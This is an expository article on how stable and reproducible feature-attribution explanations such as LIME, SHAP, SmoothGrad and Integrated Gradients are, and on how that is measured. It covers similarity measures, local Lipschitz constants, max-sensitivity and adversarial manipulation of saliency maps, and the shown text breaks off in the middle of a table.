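# Stability, repeatability, reproducibility and generalisability of feature-attribution explanations, and how they are measured

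## What an attribution depends on, and how two attributions are compared

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The method that produces the scores is called an explainer. People mostly use feature attribution on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks with millions of parameters or large collections of decision trees. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked when to trust these scores. One group of answers is that the scores should stay roughly the same if someone slightly changes the input, reruns the explainer, retrains the model or leaves out some of the training data.

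In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model uses tabular data to predict that a patient has the flu. The explainer returns a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with their knowledge of flu and decide whether to act on the prediction.

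With images, the features are usually pixels. A network that detects pneumonia in a chest X-ray outputs a probability, and the explainer outputs a heatmap of the same X-ray, brightest where the pixels mattered most. Even a 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 scores, too many to read as a list, so people judge the heatmap by eye or with a formula.

Both examples are attributions that can be written as a vector $E(f, x)$ with one entry for each dimension of the input $x$ to the model $f$, as in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Some explainers produce positive and negative scores, others produce only non-negative ones, and many readers care only about how the features rank.

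### Seven explainers in outline

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), is the oldest of the common image methods. It computes the derivative $\partial F_c / \partial x$ of the model's score for a class, $F_c(x)$, which measures how fast the score changes with a tiny change in each pixel. These maps tend to look grainy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

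Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, often a black one, and moves in small steps towards the real image, averaging the gradients on the way. The score of pixel $i$ is that average multiplied by the pixel's distance from its baseline value $x'_i$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice a finite sum replaces the integral. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used 25 steps. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores regions instead of single pixels. It starts with a baseline image and adds the regions that bring the largest gain in attribution. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, which produces many small grids, called feature maps, that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each feature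 map by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds them up and enlarges the result, which is why its heatmaps are smooth and blurry.

LIME and SHAP need no access to gradients. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to treat the model as a black box, and it proceeds as follows. It first cuts the input into pieces a person can understand, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels (super-pixels) in an image. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed, and asks the model for a prediction on every copy $z$. Copies close to the original get a large weight $\pi_x(z)$ and distant ones a small weight. Finally LIME fits a simple linear model $g$ to the predictions by minimising

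$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces remain. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short, and those coefficients are the attribution.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the features as players in a game and the prediction as the payout. A feature's score is the change in the prediction when it joins the game, averaged over every order in which the features could join. Twenty features already have more than a million possible subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that exact computation is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method. Kernel SHAP, the most widely applicable version, therefore estimates the scores by fitting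 a weighted linear model, as LIME does, assuming that the features are independent.

### Where the scores come from

The notation $E(f, x)$ hides some of what goes into an attribution. LIME, SmoothGrad and Kernel SHAP (when it samples subsets) all draw random numbers, so their output also depends on an explainer seed $s$, the number that starts the random generator. The model has a history too. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, write it as $f = \mathcal{A}(D)$, the result of running a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ on a dataset $D$. They treat the algorithm as deterministic. Ordinary neural-network training is usually not, because it starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so a training seed $t$ matters as well, and so does the architecture $a$, meaning the layout of the network's layers. Written out in full, an attribution is

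$$E\big(\mathcal{A}(D, a, t),\; x,\; s\big)$$

To measure each property in the table below, researchers change one of these arguments and keep the others fixed as far as possible. The table uses their names for the properties.

| Property | What varies | What stays fixed | Result the property asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) | The input, slightly | Model, explainer | Similar attributions |
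| Run-to-run agreement | The explainer seed | Input, model, explainer settings | Similar attributions |
| Repeatability (Arun and colleagues) | The training seed, and so the learned weights | Input, architecture, training data, explainer | Similar attributions |
| Reproducibility (Arun and colleagues) | The architecture, and so the learned weights | Input, training data, explainer | Similar attributions |
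| Generalisability (Fel and colleagues) | The training data: one model saw the example, the other did not | Input, architecture, explainer | Similar attributions when both models predict correctly |
| Consistency (Fel and colleagues) | The training data, in the same way | Input, architecture, explainer | Different attributions when one model is right and the other wrong |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability with the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input within a small neighbourhood. The rows that involve two models require training a second model, which takes a lot of compute for large networks and is impossible for an outsider who can only query a finished product.

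The case for wanting similar attributions weakens further down the table. If the same explainer gives two different answers about the same model and input, at least one is inaccurate because of a flaw in the explainer. But correct explanations of two separately trained models can differ. Suppose fever and a high white-cell count nearly always occur together in the training data. One network may rely on fever and the other on the cell count, with equal success, so their correct explanations would disagree. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not match across models, but describe some robustness of this kind as an ideal trait.

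Explainers also have settings, such as the baseline image in Integrated Gradients or the number of copies in LIME. Changing a setting can alter the scores as much as changing the seed, so a fair test of any property in the table has to keep the settings fixed and report them.

### Two meanings of accuracy

The word "accurate" can apply to the model or to the explanation. Predictive accuracy is how often the model's predictions are right. Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is how accurately the attribution reflects what the model computes. An explanation can be faithful even if the model is bad, and faithful explanations of bad models are often the most useful.

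Ribeiro and colleagues built such a case on purpose. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. For one husky misclassified as a wolf, LIME attributed the prediction to the snow. Because the experimenters had planted the flaw, they knew the right explanation, which is rare in this field. They then showed ten predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

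In their other case, a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on messages held out from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that the held-out messages shared, so the test accuracy could not reveal the problem.

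Fel and colleagues note that an explainer could score high on fidelity even for a model that predicts at random, so a high fidelity score gives no assurance about the model. They treat this as a shortcoming of fidelity, but one could equally consider it correct behaviour, since a faithful explanation of a random model should reflect the model's randomness.

### One word, several properties

The literature has no settled vocabulary. Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found that authors use the same name for different quantities. They also found single quantities with several names, so what one group calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity.

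The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines "repeatability" and "reproducibility" as precision under two different sets of conditions. It is published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as the closeness of agreement between values from replicate measurements, taken on the same or similar objects under specified conditions. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.21 measurement repeatability* is precision under repeatability conditions, which JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* lists as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short time. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.25 measurement reproducibility* is precision under reproducibility conditions, which means different locations, operators and measuring systems. JCGM adds that a specification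 should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not, and papers on explanations would be easier to compare if they all did this.

Arun and colleagues use the words differently, applying "repeatability" to agreement between separately trained networks. If the trained model is the object being measured and the explainer is the instrument, repeatability in the metrological sense means agreement between runs of the same explainer on the same model and input, and retraining changes the object. One could defend their usage by treating the X-ray as the object and the network plus explainer as the instrument, but two separately trained networks would then be two instruments, which is closer to JCGM's reproducibility conditions than to its repeatability conditions. The US National Academies reserve "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, steps,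 methods and conditions, which is roughly what a metrologist would call repeatability. *Variability and reproducibility in deep learning for medical image segmentation* adopts this definition.

JCGM also warns that people sometimes write "precision" when they mean "accuracy", and the warning applies to attributions too. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is perfectly repeatable but inaccurate. An explainer that marked the centre of every picture, regardless of the model, would pass every row of the table that requires similar attributions without explaining anything.

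"Stability" has at least three uses. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it to describe how an explanation responds to small changes in the input. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a medical review from December 2025, defines it as "repeatability across runs". Fel and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic stability" from learning theory, where it refers to the effect of removing one example from the training set. They caution that this is unrelated to the stability of an explanation under changes to the input.

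"Consistency" is even more ambiguous. In SHAP, it is an axiom that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution increases or stays the same, regardless of which other features are present. In a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, it means how similar explanations remain over repeated runs on the same model and input, which the catalogue considers relevant only to explainers with a random component. Other authors use it to mean that two models with similar predictions should receive similar explanations. Fel and colleagues instead require that models with contradictory predictions should not receive the same explanation.

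Their version grew out of an earlier list. Fel and colleagues credit a 2019 survey by Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso with five major properties of a good explanation:

- fidelity
- stability
- comprehensibility, or how well people understand the explanation
- generalizability
- consistency

They note that the last two lacked a practical definition, and they supply one for each. Faithfulness and stability are separate items on the list, but that does not show whether one can be measured without the other.

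### Four measures of similarity

Every property in the table compares two attributions, and "similar" has no single meaning for lists of numbers. Four measures are common. For attributions $A$ and $B$ with $n$ scores each:

- **Euclidean distance** is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - B_i)^2}$. It is 0 for identical attributions and has no fixed upper limit.
- **Spearman correlation** looks only at ranks. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum_i r_i^2 / (n(n^2 - 1))$, where $r_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s rank in $A$ and its rank in $B$. It runs from -1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.
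- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares two images by brightness, contrast and spatial pattern, usually within small windows that it then averages. Identical images score 1. Arun and colleagues read 0 as no structural similarity, although the formula can go below zero when one pattern is the inverse of the other.
- **Top-k Jaccard overlap** takes the $k$ highest-scoring features of each attribution and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either list. It runs from 0 to 1.

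The attributions $A = (0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.10)$ and $B = (0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.10)$ cover the same four features, but the values of the first and third are swapped, a change of 0.02 in each. The squared differences sum to 0.0008, so the Euclidean distance is 0.028, about 5% of the length of $A$. The swap also moves the first feature from rank 1 to rank 3 and the third feature from rank 3 to rank 1. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - 48/60 = 0.2$.

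| Measure | Value for A and B | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | Almost identical |
| SSIM (four scores as one window, without the usual small constants) | 0.987 | Almost identical |
| Spearman correlation | 0.2 | Barely related |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | Complete disagreement |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | Mostly different |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | Identical |

A researcher could report any of these verdicts without making an arithmetical error. The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Doubling every score in $A$ produces a Euclidean distance of 0.53 from the original, nearly twenty times the earlier distance, but leaves the ranking and every top-k set unchanged.

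The right measure of agreement depends on how the reader will use the attribution. A loan applicant who receives only the main reason for a refusal would get a different reason from $A$ than from $B$, so top-1 overlap is the appropriate measure. An analyst choosing which three features to keep would choose the same three from either. There is also a good argument that scores as close as 0.31 and 0.29 should not be ranked at all, because their order means little.

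For images, Spearman correlation weights the ranking of thousands of unimportant background pixels as heavily as that of the few bright ones, so background noise can lower the correlation even when the visible hot spot doesn't move. Fel and colleagues point out that position can also mislead, since two heatmaps can highlight the same pixels when the model used different visual features there, and two distant hot spots can mark the same feature after an object has moved. They therefore compare attributions only for the same image.

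They considered six candidate measures, including SSIM, Spearman correlation and Euclidean distance, and ran two sanity checks on them. They chose one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation because they see an attribution as essentially a ranking of features. They call the choice of measure an open problem. By their measure, the distance between $A$ and $B$ is 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Oddly, because the measure uses the absolute value, a completely reversed ranking, with a correlation of -1, has a distance of 0, the same as a perfect match.

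The choice of similarity measure may already have affected published rankings of explainers. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared heatmaps from two network architectures by Spearman correlation and found that Grad-CAM's were the most similar. Arun and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with SSIM and found that XRAI's were the most similar. The two papers may differ in other ways, so the measure may not be the only cause.

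## Stability under small changes to the input

If two chest X-rays differ only by a little sensor noise, and a network gives both the same probability of pneumonia, most people would expect nearly the same heatmap. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) turned this expectation into a measurable requirement, which they called robustness in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* and stability in a companion paper.

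They give two reasons why explanations should be stable. First, for an explanation to be valid around a point, it should stay roughly constant near that point, whatever form it takes. Second, people who want to predict what the model will do with similar inputs can use a stable explanation in place of the complicated model within a small neighbourhood.

The first reason applies to some explainers more than others. LIME's linear model should describe a whole neighbourhood, whereas the gradient at one point carries no information about the gradient at nearby points. The second reason holds only if the stable explanation is also accurate.

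### The local Lipschitz constant

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit on how fast its output can change relative to its input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola apply the idea locally, since nobody expects very different inputs to have the same explanation. For a fixed model, with $E(x)$ as the attribution for input $x$, their estimate at a point $x_i$ is

$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|E(x_i) - E(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

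where $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every input within a distance $\epsilon$. (Their formula has "argmax", but the quantity they report is the maximum itself.) A value of 0 means that the attribution is the same throughout the neighbourhood. A value of 5 means that for some nearby input, the attribution moved five times as far as the input did.

Their experiments use $\epsilon = 0.1$ and replace the ball with a box, in which every feature can change by up to 0.1, because a box is easier to search. The box includes points much further from the centre than the ball's radius of 0.1. For an image of 784 pixels, its corners are $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the centre.

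Tiny changes make sense for a temperature but not for a category. A criminal charge is either a felony or a misdemeanour, and a model's response to a charge that is 7% felony tells nobody anything about real cases. For such data they replace the ball with the observed examples that fall inside it:

$$\tilde{L}_X(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in X,\; 0 < \|x_i - x_j\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(x_i) - E(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i - x_j\|_2}$$

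Here $X$ is a finite sample, such as the test set, so a computer can check every pair. They describe this as a weaker notion of stability, and it is, because a person with no near neighbours in the sample gets no stability value.

The choice of radius depends on how the data are coded. If a table codes categories as zeros and ones, two people who differ in one category are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 only pairs people whose categories all match. The distance must also be greater than zero, which the formula leaves implicit. This condition matters because real tables often contain people with identical records.

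### Two examples by hand

The linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ has the gradient $(3, -1, 0.5)$ at every input, so gradient attribution has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Gradient-times-input, another common explainer, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and returns $(3x_1, -x_2, 0.5x_3)$. If $x_1$ alone rises by 0.1, this attribution changes by 0.3, a ratio of 3. No other direction gives a larger ratio, so the constant is 3, the largest absolute weight. Both explainers describe the model exactly, but only gradient attribution gets a perfect stability score.

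The function $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, known as ReLU and used in many neural networks, has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. With a radius of 0.1, the neighbourhood of $x = 0.2$ runs from 0.1 to 0.3, where the slope is always 1, so the gradient's constant is 0. The neighbourhood of $x = 0.05$ includes the kink at zero. The attribution changes by 1 over a distance of 0.05, so the constant is $1/0.05 = 20$ (taking the slope at zero to be 0).

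| Local Lipschitz constant, radius 0.1 | $x = 0.2$ | $x = 0.05$ | $x = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Gradient, every score multiplied by ten | 0 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient's constant grows without limit near the kink. Like Euclidean distance, the constant depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the constant by ten, as the second row shows.

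Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of the constant is ideal and that they interpret it by comparing explainers, but differences in scale can distort this comparison. They also call the constant unitless, which is true only if attributions and inputs have the same units. A gradient is in units of output per unit of input, whereas a SHAP score is in units of output. One remedy is to normalise the scores before comparing them, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) do in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by dividing each map by the sum of its scores.

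### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first used standard tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. They trained a random forest on each table, sampled points from the test set and searched around each point for the neighbour that gave the largest ratio. They tested only LIME and SHAP on these tables because the other explainers need access to a network's internals. In an example from the Boston housing data, two almost identical inputs received considerably different explanations.

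Some of that difference may have accurately reflected the model's behaviour. A random forest's prediction is constant within small boxes of the input space and jumps at their edges, so an accurate explanation can also change abruptly there.

This difficulty does not arise with the COMPAS data, which contain demographic features and risk scores for reoffending. The model was a logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final S-shaped curve, so there is little reason for explanations to differ between similar people. The researchers computed the observed-data version of the constant on about 600 test examples and showed the explanations for the pair with the largest value.

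For images, they tested a convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they added random noise to a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. They varied most for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. They then searched for the worst-case change to each of 100 digits. These changes affected every explainer significantly. LIME was affected most, which they attribute to its use of a few large patches of pixels.

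Their best-known example is a photograph of a bull mastiff, classified by a ResNet, a much larger network. They altered the photograph so slightly that it looks the same to the eye and the class probability fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map changed markedly. They ran this search on only a few images because each one took so much computation, so their results show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

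They concluded that most of the explainers were not robust, and that LIME and SHAP were less stable than gradient methods. The evidence for that comparison is weaker than the evidence for the general finding, partly because of the researchers' search method.

The search used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical estimate of where the ratio is high and tries the most promising points. It was limited to 40 calls for LIME and SHAP, which were slower, and 200 for every other explainer. (The companion paper gives the limit of 40 for LIME alone.) Such a search can miss the true maximum, and a shorter one will usually miss it by more. The lower limit therefore probably made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they were, and equal limits would have widened the gap.

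LIME's random sampling has the opposite effect and can raise the measured ratio of change in explanation to change in input. If explanations from two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.02 and the search tries a neighbour 0.01 away, the ratio is about 2 even when the model behaves identically at both points. The workshop paper does not say whether the researchers fixed the explainer seed. This omission and the problem of scale make it hard to know how much of LIME's poor result came from real sensitivity to the input.

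### Building stability into the model

In the companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the same two researchers designed a network that produces its own explanation. It starts from a linear model but lets the weights depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is a short list of features or learned concepts, and a neural network computes the weights $\theta(x)$, which serve as the explanation. Without a constraint, $\theta(x)$ could change so much between neighbouring inputs that it would explain nothing. Training therefore adds a penalty, $\lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\|$, where $J_h$ contains the derivatives of $h$. When $h(x) = x$, the gradient of $f$ is $\theta(x)$ plus a term that arises because the weights change with $x$. The penalty shrinks that term, so the model behaves locally like a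 linear model with weights $\theta(x)$.

On MNIST, the network classified 99.11% of test digits correctly with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest. On COMPAS and a breast-cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although a moderate penalty often improved accuracy, probably by reducing overfitting.

Their network was much more stable than every other explainer they tested. They could search for its worst case using gradients, a stronger method than the one they used for the others, so the search did not favour their network. But they had trained it to have weights that change slowly with the input, which is the same property they then measured, so the test was less demanding for their network than for the other explainers. The approach also cannot be used to explain an existing model.

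### Max-sensitivity

The local Lipschitz constant can be infinite for the gradients of a ReLU network, as the kink example suggests. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that drops the division by distance:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(E, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|E(f, y) - E(f, x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is the largest distance the attribution moves when the input changes by at most $r$. It is finite whenever the scores are bounded, and it never exceeds $r$ times the local Lipschitz constant. For the gradient of $\max(0, x)$ with radius 0.1, max-sensitivity is 0 at $x = 0.2$ and 1 at both $x = 0.05$ and $x = 0.001$. It still depends on the scale of the scores.

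In practice, researchers estimate it by adding random noise to the input several times and taking the largest change. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, still does this. The estimate depends heavily on the number of tries, and *NoiseGrad* (2021) used 10. With 10 random points in the kink example, the chance of missing the change is about 6% at $x = 0.05$, where a quarter of the neighbourhood lies below zero. At $x = 0.099$, only 0.5% of the neighbourhood lies below zero, and the chance rises to 95%. An image has thousands of directions to search instead of one, so a low estimate may only mean that too few points were tried.

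Yeh and colleagues also point out that an explainer with a constant output gets the best possible max-sensitivity. A recent benchmark by Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), illustrates the problem. They argue that ordinary noise matters more in deployment than the worst case, so they average the change in the attribution, $\Delta(x)$, over small random disturbances. They report $1/(1 + \Delta(x))$, which is 1 for a perfectly steady explanation. Gradient-based and Shapley-based explainers were often unstable, while measures such as mutual information scored consistently higher. But mutual information describes how strongly a feature and the output are related across a whole dataset. Its high stability is expected because it gives no separate explanation for each input, which also makes it a poor alternative to SHAP.

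### Why smoothing makes attributions steadier

Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging an explainer's output over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the original explainer's average max-sensitivity around the same point. This holds because the difference between two averages can't be larger than the average of the differences. Averaging can therefore help a lot when the explainer is very sensitive at a few points and steady elsewhere.

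On MNIST, smoothing cut the max-sensitivity of the gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.77 to 0.22. On ImageNet, it cut the max-sensitivity of gradient-times-input from 1.16 to 0.59. On CIFAR-10, however, the figure was 1.15 both before and after smoothing, although the paper's text describes an improvement on every dataset.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features. C-LIME draws altered copies of the input from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on it, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and fits a linear model without weighting the copies or limiting the number of features. With unlimited samples, the two methods return the same attribution.

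The proof compares two clouds. SmoothGrad at $x$ averages the gradient over a cloud centred on $x$, and SmoothGrad at $x'$ averages the same gradient over a cloud centred on $x'$. If the two points are close compared with $\sigma$, the clouds mostly overlap, and the overlapping part contributes equally to both averages. Any difference has to come from the rest, where the gradient is never longer than some maximum $G$. With $p_x$ and $p_{x'}$ as the densities of the clouds and $\bar{E}$ as the smoothed attribution,

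$$\|\bar{E}(x) - \bar{E}(x')\| \;\le\; G \int |p_x(a) - p_{x'}(a)|\, da \;\le\; \frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

A SmoothGrad attribution can change at a rate of at most $G/\sigma$, where $G$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the width of the cloud of noisy inputs, regardless of the number of features. The published theorem gives a limit of $G/(2\sigma)$, which is too small because the proof drops a factor of two when it replaces an integral with a standard measure of distance between distributions. For example, the slope of $f(x) = |x|$ never exceeds 1, so the published limit would be $0.5/\sigma$, but the function's SmoothGrad attribution changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at zero.

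For $\max(0, x)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the upper bound on SmoothGrad's constant is 10 everywhere, and the actual constant is never above 4. The raw gradient's constant reached 20 at $x = 0.05$ and 1,000 at $x = 0.001$. Smoothing doesn't help at every point. At $x = 0.2$ it raises the constant from 0 to about 1.4, because it spreads the sudden change at the kink over a wider range of inputs.

The guarantee assumes unlimited samples. To see how many are enough, Agarwal and colleagues explained small networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping, comparing each input with 10 close neighbours. SmoothGrad's attributions settled after about 200 noisy copies, while C-LIME needed more and stayed slightly less steady. Both settled faster with a smaller $\sigma$, because a finite sample from a narrow cloud produces less random variation. However, a smaller $\sigma$ also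 weakens the guarantee.

### Smoother models

The other quantity in that limit, $G$, belongs to the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, studied how the model's smoothness affects several other explainers, including SHAP. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that two nearby inputs from the data have similar attributions:

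$$P\big(\|E(x) - E(x')\| \le \lambda \|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\big)$$

They likewise call the model probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of nearby pairs of inputs, its predictions differ by no more than $L$ times the distance between them. Unlike a single worst-case constant, this definition allows for a model that is mostly smooth but changes sharply in a few places.

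A SHAP score is an average of differences between two predictions. If each prediction changes by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, the score changes by at most twice that. Taking the Euclidean distance over all $d$ features' scores multiplies this bound by $\sqrt{d}$, so SHAP is astute with $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$, with probability at least $1 - \beta$. The failure rate $\beta$ can be larger than $\alpha$, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, and the model may be less smooth on those inputs than on real data.

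With 100 features, $\lambda$ is 20 times $L$, a loose guarantee that Khan and colleagues acknowledge could be tightened. They also trained the same four-layer network with strong, weak and no limits on its Lipschitz constant, and stricter limits produced more stable explanations. The guarantee doesn't cover the usual version of LIME for tabular data, which sorts each feature's values into bins before fitting its linear model. If a bin ends at 30, two people aged 29.9 and 30.1 could receive completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

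### Deliberate attacks

An attacker who wants to change an explanation performs much the same search as someone measuring max-sensitivity. Subhash and colleagues note that the attacker also tries to keep the model's output the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three explainers, including gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients, on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They changed each pixel slightly in whichever direction altered the attribution map most, and repeated this up to 300 times while keeping the predicted label the same. In one case, the attack moved the map's bright region from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. Even after random changes of 8 intensity levels per pixel, the original and new maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. But the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same under random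 noise, so a measure based on position would have shown less instability.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can alter an image to produce a heatmap of the attacker's choice. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat, and in another case made the heatmap spell out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. The attack worked on six explanation methods, each tested on 100 images, and every image kept its predicted class.

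Dombrowski and colleagues explain this instability geometrically. The inputs that give the same output as the original image form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's maximum curvature multiplied by the distance moved along it. They then replaced the network's kinks with smooth curves when computing the explanation, which largely restored the original maps. An attacker who knows about this defence can target the smoothed explainer directly, but the attack is much less effective.

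In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe such manipulation as well documented. It matters most when someone has a motive to mislead, such as a lender who wants to hide why it refused a loan. For ordinary use, the results with random noise are more informative.

### Should an explanation be steadier than the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not attribute their findings to faults in the explainers. Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the network is at a particular input. That sensitivity changed under the attack, and the method measured it correctly both before and after. Similarly, the constant of 20 for $\max(0, x)$ accurately indicates a nearby kink.

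Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave open whether an explanation should be robust when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with the relevant noise varying between images. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noisy pixels, because they affect the output. The features that the model uses consistently would be more useful to someone who wants to learn about the objects themselves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may need to be even more robust than the model.

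That extra steadiness makes the attribution less accurate. At $x = 0.05$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives $\max(0, x)$ a slope of 0.69, although the true slope there is 1. Other researchers prefer to penalise changes in an attribution only when the model's behaviour stays the same. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a study of image models, uses a measure of this kind alongside the local Lipschitz constant.

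## Measuring explanation change against the model's own change

The local Lipschitz constant compares how far an attribution moved with how far the input moved. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that this comparison assumes the model treats both inputs alike. Two close inputs can activate different neurons even when the model predicts the same class for both, and a faithful explanation should then differ between them. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on a toy dataset. Every slightly shifted copy of a point kept its predicted class, but some produced hidden-layer values that resembled those of the other class.

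For example, suppose a lender scores an applicant's risk as the larger of two warning signs, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Applicants with values (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both score 1.00. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second. Both attributions are correct, although each gives all the weight to a different feature.

Sarpong and Commey note that the gradient of a ReLU network often behaves like this, because it jumps at the network's kinks while the output barely moves. In a smooth network the gradient changes gradually, but the model still determines how fast. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows this for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$. This gradient can change quickly only if the weights $w$ are large or $H$ bends sharply.

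### Three relative measures

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues therefore propose three measures with the same numerator and different denominators:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\rVert_p}{\max\big(D(x, x'),\; \epsilon_{min}\big)}$$

Here $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs that the model assigns to the same class as $x$. The division in the numerator is done feature by feature, so the numerator measures percentage changes in the scores. Despite the measures' names, a high value means an unstable explanation.

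In the table, $h(x)$ stands for the values in a hidden layer and $z(x)$ for the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The last two columns show the measures applied to the two loan applicants. The model is written there as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with a hidden layer that holds $x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$.

| Measure | $D(x, x')$ | $D$ for the applicants | Score for the correct gradient |
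|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\lVert (x - x')/x \rVert_p$ | 0.014 | 99 |
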